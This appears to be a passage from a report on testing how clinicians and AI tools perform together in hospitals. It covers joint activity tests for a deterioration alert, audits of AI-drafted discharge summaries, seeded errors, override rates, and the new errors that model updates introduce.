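In the study reported in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the predictions were good for some patients and misleading for others. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance with mediocre predictions fell in between, but the article gives no figure for it. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

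These percentages are relative to the gap between participants' average ratings for emergencies and for other patients without AI. If those averages were 7 and 4, a 100% loss would be a shift of three points in the wrong direction, enough for an emergency to be rated like an ordinary case.

The researchers had some reason to expect better, because the algorithm did poorly on certain cases that participants found easy without AI. Each could in principle have made up for the other's weaknesses. Instead, misleading predictions led participants to misjudge those easy cases. Follow-up analyses suggested that this happened because participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, not because they were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

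Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo thought had overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

About 97% of the participants were students, mostly undergraduates. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how an experienced ward team would do. Participants also rated their concern without having to act on it, and they could not examine the patient as a nurse at the bedside could. The size of the effect might therefore differ on a ward, but its direction agrees with the experiments on biased X-ray models and faulty prescribing alerts, in which wrong output also left people worse off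 than no output.

### Why the test must include bad output

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises two minimum requirements that the researchers derived from these results: hospitals should measure how people and AI perform together, and they should do so across the full range from strong to weak AI performance.

An average can hide why the second requirement is needed. Suppose that a good prediction improves nurses' performance by 60% and a misleading one worsens it by 110%. If one prediction in 20 is misleading, the average effect is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110, a gain of about 52%. The average would stay positive until more than a third of the predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average would not learn that its nurses could no longer recognise an emergency when the software missed it.

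Joint Activity Testing plots the performance of people and machine together against the difficulty of the cases. If performance declines gradually, staff can probably cope with cases slightly harder than those tested. A sudden collapse shows that the arrangement is brittle. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say they designed the method to help anticipate situations that nobody has tested. Such forecasts still depend on the tested cases resembling the untested ones in the ways that matter.

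The method's developers acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data. They also warn against just fixing each failure a test reveals. Tests always miss some failures, and a fix can introduce new ones, so staff need to be able to recover from errors that nobody predicted.

### A protocol for the ward alert

The deterioration alert described earlier, which calculates a risk score from nurses' observations, could go through a test like this:

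1. Run the alert silently for several weeks, so that it scores real patients but nobody on the ward sees the scores. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends silent deployment for measuring local performance and differences between groups of patients. It also gives the hospital a stock of real errors.
2. Choose 60 past cases: 20 in which the alert was clearly right, 20 in which it was late or borderline, and 20 in which it was misleading. The misleading ones should include patients who deteriorated without an alert. Specialists decide the right action for each case from the full record.
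3. Recruit 100 nurses, including night and agency staff, and give them only the training that they would normally receive.
4. Give each nurse 12 cases, four of each kind. At random, she sees two of each kind with the alert and two without it. "Without" should mean the way the ward works now, including any paper chart that the alert would replace.
5. Write down the pass criteria and the method of analysis before the first session.
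6. Run the sessions in a simulated ward with ordinary interruptions. Record what each nurse does, which records she opens, and how long she takes to correct a wrong decision. At the end, ask her what she thought the alert had checked.
7. Report the results separately for each kind of case.
8. If the alert passes, introduce it on one ward first, with extra supervision.

The silent period matters because performance often drops when a system is used outside the laboratory. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) cites a program for classifying skin lesions that was more accurate than clinicians on images similar to its training data, but did significantly worse on other images.

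Simulation can also reveal changes in behaviour that nobody thought to measure. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, medical trainees practised handing over patients from the operating room to intensive care while an AI system recorded them. The trainees spoke differently when they knew it was recording, which a test of the software on existing recordings could not have shown.

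With 100 nurses, the test of the alert would give 200 decisions for each kind of case with the alert and 200 without it. The results might look like this:

| Alert's performance | Right decisions without the alert | Right decisions with it | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Criterion set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly right | 70% | 88% | +18 (+10 to +26) | The interval excludes a gain of less than 5 points | Pass |
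| Late or borderline | 72% | 74% | +2 (−7 to +11) | The interval excludes a loss of more than 5 points | Not shown |
| Misleading | 80% | 52% | −28 (−37 to −19) | The interval excludes a loss of more than 10 points | Fail |

Nurses did slightly better with the alert on the borderline cases, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of more than five points. If the hospital had not written a criterion in advance, it would be tempted to call this a pass. The intervals also treat decisions as independent, although decisions by the same nurse or about the same patient tend to be alike. A statistician should allow for this when planning the test.

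The alert could still do more good than harm overall. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the alert is clearly right for 900, borderline for 80 and misleading for 20. Nurses would make about 164 more right decisions in the first two groups and about six fewer in the last. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if a mistake in a misleading case was about 29 times as serious as a mistake in the others. This is possible if the misleading cases are emergencies and most of the other decisions concern how soon to repeat a blood test. The hospital should therefore agree on how serious each kind of mistake is when it sets the criteria, so that a wish to defend the results cannot influence that judgement.

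The hospital doesn't have to reject the alert after a failed test. If the answers in step 6 show that most nurses took silence to mean the patient was stable, the hospital could display the age of the last observations and repeat the test with new cases. The prediction tests described earlier can help show whether nurses' beliefs have changed, but the hospital needs the joint test to find out whether they now make different decisions.

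*Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review, argues that evaluation should also cover workload, recovery from failure and whether clinicians keep their own skills. An alert might help nurses with most patients but weaken their ability to notice deterioration when it is out of service. A single session can't measure that loss of skill, so the hospital would need to retest some nurses without the alert after several months.

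Few published studies come close to such a test. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on AI systems that met its definition of agentic, and only two of those reports evaluated nurses working with the AI in live care.

### Comparing drafts with signed versions

Once software is in use, a hospital can no longer choose the cases, but it can collect many more. For software that drafts discharge summaries, the most useful record is the unedited draft together with the version the doctor signed. Many systems overwrite the draft, so before the software goes live, the hospital should ask the supplier to keep it.

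An auditor takes a random sample of these pairs and lists the errors in each draft. She then checks whether each error is still in the signed version and whether the doctor added new ones. She should do this a few days after discharge, once late notes, such as the cardiologist's, have reached the record.

In the emergency department trial that Yesil describes, doctors caught 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations, or 27%. With so few errors, the true share could be quite different. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p among n errors, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

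(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 6 out of 22, the interval runs from about 13% to 48%. If the hospital had decided beforehand that doctors must catch at least half of these errors, the audit would be enough to show that they fell short. It would not be enough to show whether they met a minimum of 40%, which falls within the interval.

A small audit is even worse at showing improvement. Suppose the hospital trains its doctors and the next audit finds that they caught 10 of 22 errors, or 45%. The interval would be about 27% to 65%, and the difference between the audits could easily be due to chance. If doctors caught the same 27% of ten times as many errors, the interval would narrow to 22% to 34%. The trial found its 22 errors in 58 drafts, so collecting 220 errors would take about 580 drafts.

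The interval accounts only for chance variation. It doesn't allow for errors the auditor missed or for the possibility that a few careless doctors signed most of the faulty drafts. A second auditor can independently check part of the sample to see how many errors the first one missed.

### Seeded errors and their limits

If a system rarely makes dangerous errors, even a large audit may contain only a few. A hospital can collect evidence faster by seeding errors (planting known mistakes to see whether staff catch them). One measure suggested in *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for nursing, is the rate at which audits detect AI-related documentation errors in simulated or real notes.

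Hospitals should not plant errors in real patients' documents. A wrong dose in a discharge summary could reach a pharmacy before anyone removed it, because a safeguard meant to intercept it might fail. Even if the safeguard worked, a doctor might already have quoted the wrong dose to the patient.

Fictional patients avoid most of this danger. When radiologists or pharmacists already handle cases for people they have never met, an invented case can go through their normal queue with the same safeguards as the inserted mammograms, as long as it also can't trigger a real prescription or bill. A ward doctor would immediately notice that a patient was invented, so tests of ward discharges should use a simulation.

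Each seeded case takes time from a real patient, so the hospital should use few of them and suspend them when a department is overstretched. Staff should agree to the programme in advance and learn the result soon after each case. They may also start to dismiss odd output as a test, so the hospital should tell them to treat every error as real and report it in the usual way.

The hospital should use the results to judge the handover rather than individual pharmacists, since one pharmacist may see only four seeded errors in a year. If a department misses 50 out of 100, its true miss rate is probably between 40% and 60%, which is good reason to change how the work is done.

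### Override rates and incident reports

Software can automatically count how often staff reject its output. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends tracking these overrides after release, along with near misses and signs that staff are tired of alerts. The number of overrides doesn't show whether staff rejected the right outputs.

Two hypothetical wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Staff on each ward override 50 recommendations, a rate of 5%. On one ward, staff override 40 of the wrong recommendations, so ten errors get through. On the other, they override only five of the wrong ones, so 45 errors get through, and they also reject 45 good recommendations.

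The override rate can also fall because the software has improved, or because nurses have stopped overriding outputs they disagree with because every override requires a written justification. A sudden change is still worth investigating. An auditor can check a sample of accepted and overridden outputs to see which were right.

Incident reports can supply what the counts leave out, if the form asks for it. An ordinary form would record what the nurse in the opening example did after the alarm, but not what she believed about the pump. A few extra questions would fill the gap:

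| Question on the form | Answer from the nurse in the opening example |
|---|---|
| What did you think the system had done or checked? | "I thought it adjusted for everything on the drug chart." |
| What made you think so? | "The ward's old pump checked the chart before it started." |
| What did the screen show? | "Maximum rate reached. Take over." |
| What would you have done if you had known otherwise? | "Cut the insulin as the steroid wore off." |
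| Which version of the system were you using? | The software fills this in |

As with interviews, the reporter should answer within a day or so. She also needs to know that an honest answer won't count against her. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* calls for a way to report suspected malfunctions and override the AI without fear of professional consequences. One report of a false belief doesn't show how many people share it, but the hospital can then ask everyone else on the ward about it.

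The number of error reports is a poor measure of safety because it may rise when staff get better at noticing errors, and it will stay low if nobody notices them. *NAIL-G* suggests counting AI-related incidents and near misses each quarter and measuring how long the hospital takes to deal with them. The hospital at least has control over the time it takes.

### How a better version can make the team worse

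A software update can invalidate what users have learned about a system. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a doctor who uses a classifier that predicts hospital readmission with 95% accuracy. After a year, she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

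They measure how far an update preserves earlier successes with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. A numerical version of their example shows why new errors matter. Among 1,000 patients, the old version is wrong about 50 young patients with low blood pressure. The doctor knows this, decides those cases herself and gets 40 of them right. The new version is right about all 50 but wrong about 20 elderly patients who take a particular drug.

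| | Old version | New version, old beliefs | New version, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right on its own | 950 | 980 | 980 |
| Recommendations the doctor accepts | 950 | 950 | 980 |
| Accepted recommendations that are right | 950 | 930 | 980 |
| Cases she decides herself | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, right | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Total right | 990 | 970 | 996 |

The classifier improves by three percentage points, but the doctor and classifier together get worse by two, because the doctor accepts the classifier's new errors and still overrides it where her corrections are no longer needed. Once she learns where the classifier now makes errors, the two perform better together than ever before.

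The compatibility score in this example is 930 ÷ 950, or 0.98. A high score does not show where the new errors fall, so a hospital needs to check that too. The errors would do much less harm if they all concerned patients whom the doctor always assessed herself. Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a user if it stays right in every case where she trusts the system and the old version was right.

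In an experiment on this effect, online workers played a game of 150 rounds. In each round, an AI assistant judged whether an object was defective. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Halfway through, an update raised the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players the update only removed errors, while for others it also introduced new ones.

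Players whose update introduced new errors scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate assistant, because they had to relearn when the assistant made mistakes. Updates that introduced no new errors raised scores. Players saw the result of every decision immediately, and their performance eventually stabilized. A doctor who rarely finds out what happened to her patients could take much longer to recover.

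Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates by training models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. For one type of model that predicted deaths in hospital, a standard accuracy measure (the area under the curve) rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40, meaning the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Few real updates involve such a large change in training data. For another type of model on the same task, compatibility was 0.76, so a large gain in performance doesn't always bring so many new errors.

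Developers can reduce the problem during training. A program normally learns by minimising a penalty for its errors, called a loss. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A higher λ makes the new version preserve more of the old version's successes. In the simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could make the new version less accurate.

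### Updates to language models

LLM updates also bring both gains and losses. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions and instructions, running each item 50 times on each model. They counted an item as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

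The average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, with reliably better results on 11.3% of the items and reliably worse results on 8.3%. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but hardly at all when the marking ignored small differences in format. A doctor might not notice a small format difference, but it could stop another program from reading a drug list. These were not clinical tasks, so the figures don't measure how often a discharge summary would get worse.

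Each case needs to be run more than once, because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. Xu and Wu cite earlier research on smaller models in which a single run missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed.

A hospital also can't count on software to flag the errors an update introduces. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", answers that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. The negative flip rate, the share of previously right answers that become wrong, equals 1 minus the compatibility score. They tested several warning signs, including the new model's confidence and how much its output had changed, and found that the best sign varied with the task and the update. Their models were fairly small and openly available, and most of the signs require access to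 a model's internal workings that commercial suppliers don't provide.

A summary can't simply be scored as right or wrong, so free text needs a broader measure. A hospital could score each drug entry or follow-up instruction separately. *MUSCLE* (2024) adds that if a new version can't improve on a wrong answer, it should at least stay consistent with what users expect. A doctor who has learned to correct one habitual mistake may miss a different one in the same place.

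Going back to an old version of an AI system isn't a safe default. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of the previously correct judgements wrong, while moving back made 21.8% wrong. Staff who have adapted to a new version also need to be told when the system goes back to the old one.

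Users are unlikely to notice an update by themselves. In *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people searched for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight rounds, one of two face-recognition models supplied the results, and participants then said whether the model had changed since the previous round. They were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, even though the older model returned an average of 378 results and the newer one 20. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't.

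Nearly every round used a new portrait, which made comparison difficult. But the researchers had asked participants to look for changes, and a nurse on a busy shift has no such prompt. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. An announcement should therefore list the errors the update introduced and those it fixed. Announcing only "improved accuracy" would encourage the doctor in the readmission example to trust the classifier more for the patients it now gets wrong.

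### When to test again, and who decides

Repeating the joint test after every small change would be too expensive. Instead, a hospital can keep a few hundred saved cases, run each several times through the old and new versions, and ask clinicians to review the new errors. If these errors occur in cases where staff usually accept the output, the hospital should repeat the joint test before release.

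| What has happened | What to test | Whom to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, its instructions or its settings, or goes back to an old version | The saved cases on both versions, then a joint test if staff would accept the new errors | Everyone who uses the output, if its errors have changed |
| The hospital changes which records the software receives | Cases that depend on those records | Staff who supply or check them |
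| A new ward or group of patients starts to use it | Silent running, then a joint test on that ward | The new ward |
| Someone who used to check the output stops doing so | A joint test without that check | Everyone later in the workflow |
| An audit result falls below the limit set in advance | The type of error that staff missed | Staff who didn't know about it, if that was the cause |
| An incident report reveals a dangerous false belief | Whether other staff share the belief | Those who do |
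| The override rate changes sharply | A sample of accepted and rejected outputs | Nobody until the cause is clear |

New staff need onboarding whatever the test results are.

The hospital may have little choice about when an update happens. Xu and Wu note that suppliers retire commercial models on published schedules, and customers must move to a newer model or lose access. The contract should therefore guarantee a period in which both versions are available for testing, and notice of every change, including changes to the supplier's instructions to the model.

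Each handover needs one named owner. Preston and colleagues warn that hazards go unnoticed when nobody is clearly responsible for watching a system. For the ward alert, the owner could be a senior nurse or doctor who uses it. They would need paid time for the role and the authority to suspend the alert. The IT department would tell the owner about every planned change, and ward managers would release staff for tests and training. Someone who did not choose or buy the system should carry out the audits. This arrangement is based on reasoning rather than evidence that it works better than others, because the review of agentic AI in nursing found no study that had evaluated accountability after an AI error.

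Ownership should not be used to blame whoever was on duty. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* says that nurses should not bear sole responsibility for a system's limitations. The owner is also not always on duty, so the nurse in charge of each shift needs to know how to switch the alert off, whom to tell, and how often to observe each patient until the alert is working again.
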